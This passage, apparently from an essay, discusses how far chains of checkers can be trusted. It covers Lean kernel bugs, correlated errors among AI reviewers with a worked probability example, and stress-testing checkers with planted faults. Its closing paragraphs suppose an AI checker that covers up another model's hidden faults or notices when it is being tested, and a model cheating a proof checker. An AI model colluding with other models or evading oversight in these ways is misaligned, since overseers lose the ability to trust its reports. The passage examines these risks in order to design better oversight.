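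The fault was in Lean's runtime, not its kernel. It affected every stable version up to and including 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The fault casts no real doubt on the result, because nanoda doesn't run on Lean's runtime and Sutherland built con-leche with a later version that contains the fix.

Correlation between models can work in the defenders' favour. Gopinathan reported the bug in Lean's kernel only about a week after someone reported the nanoda bug that Kumar's "disproof" exploited. De Moura mentions Breitner's hypothesis that the reports came so close together because models had just become strong enough to find the kernel bug. If so, a developer who runs the best available models against a checker will tend to find the bugs that a model trying to cheat would find, and can fix them first. This gives less protection against a model stronger than any the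 defenders have.

### Language models that judge plans

No proof like con-leche's exists for a language model that judges an essay or a bus plan. Nobody can say exactly what makes a plan good or derive from a model's parameters which plans it will approve. People can only estimate the model's error rate from cases where they know the answer.

Suppose that 30% of plans have a serious fault, and that each AI reviewer approves 20% of the faulty plans and 90% of the sound ones. A plan approved by one reviewer has about a 9% chance of being faulty. If three independent reviewers approve it, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But if the reviewers always give the same verdict, the chance stays at about 9% no matter how many of them approve.

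To find the true figure between 0.5% and 9%, the council would need to know how often the reviewers miss the same faults. It could test them by planting faults, such as a route under a low bridge, but people can only plant faults they can think of. The reviewers may all miss other faults, such as one caused by an assumption about commuting that is common in the text they all learned from.

### When another link is worth adding

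Another check gives more reason to trust a result if it would probably have caught errors that the earlier checks missed. A checker's different origin therefore helps only if it changes which errors the checker makes. Lean4lean had a different author from the official kernel but inherited its bug, and two language models from rival companies may have learned from much the same text. A different method is often a better safeguard against shared errors than a different developer. A simulation of passenger journeys, for example, may be crude, but there is no reason to expect it to make a language model's typical mistakes.

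People also need an upper limit on how often the checker fails on the work it will be given. An average failure rate from ordinary cases is not enough if the prover can choose its errors. Con-leche's proof covers every possible file, including malicious ones, within its stated assumptions. When the checker is a language model, the nearest equivalent is to have another model try very hard to get known faults past it and count how many get through. This gives an estimate of the checker's failure rate against attackers of about that strength.

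Finally, people need some reason to expect the checker to report what it finds. A proof kernel is a fixed program, and its developers can read how it decides. A language model might recognise another model's hidden fault and approve the work anyway. If there is a 1% chance that a checker would always cover up such faults, the chance that it fails to report one is at least 1%, however skilful it is. Adding a second copy of the same model would do little to reduce this figure, because the copy would very likely cover them up too.

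The other AI systems in the chain can't give people a reason to trust a checker if they might be dishonest in the same way. That reason has to come from outside the chain, for example from tests in which people give the checker work by a copy of itself that contains faults they already know about, and see whether it reports them. These tests are informative only if the checker doesn't recognise them as tests.
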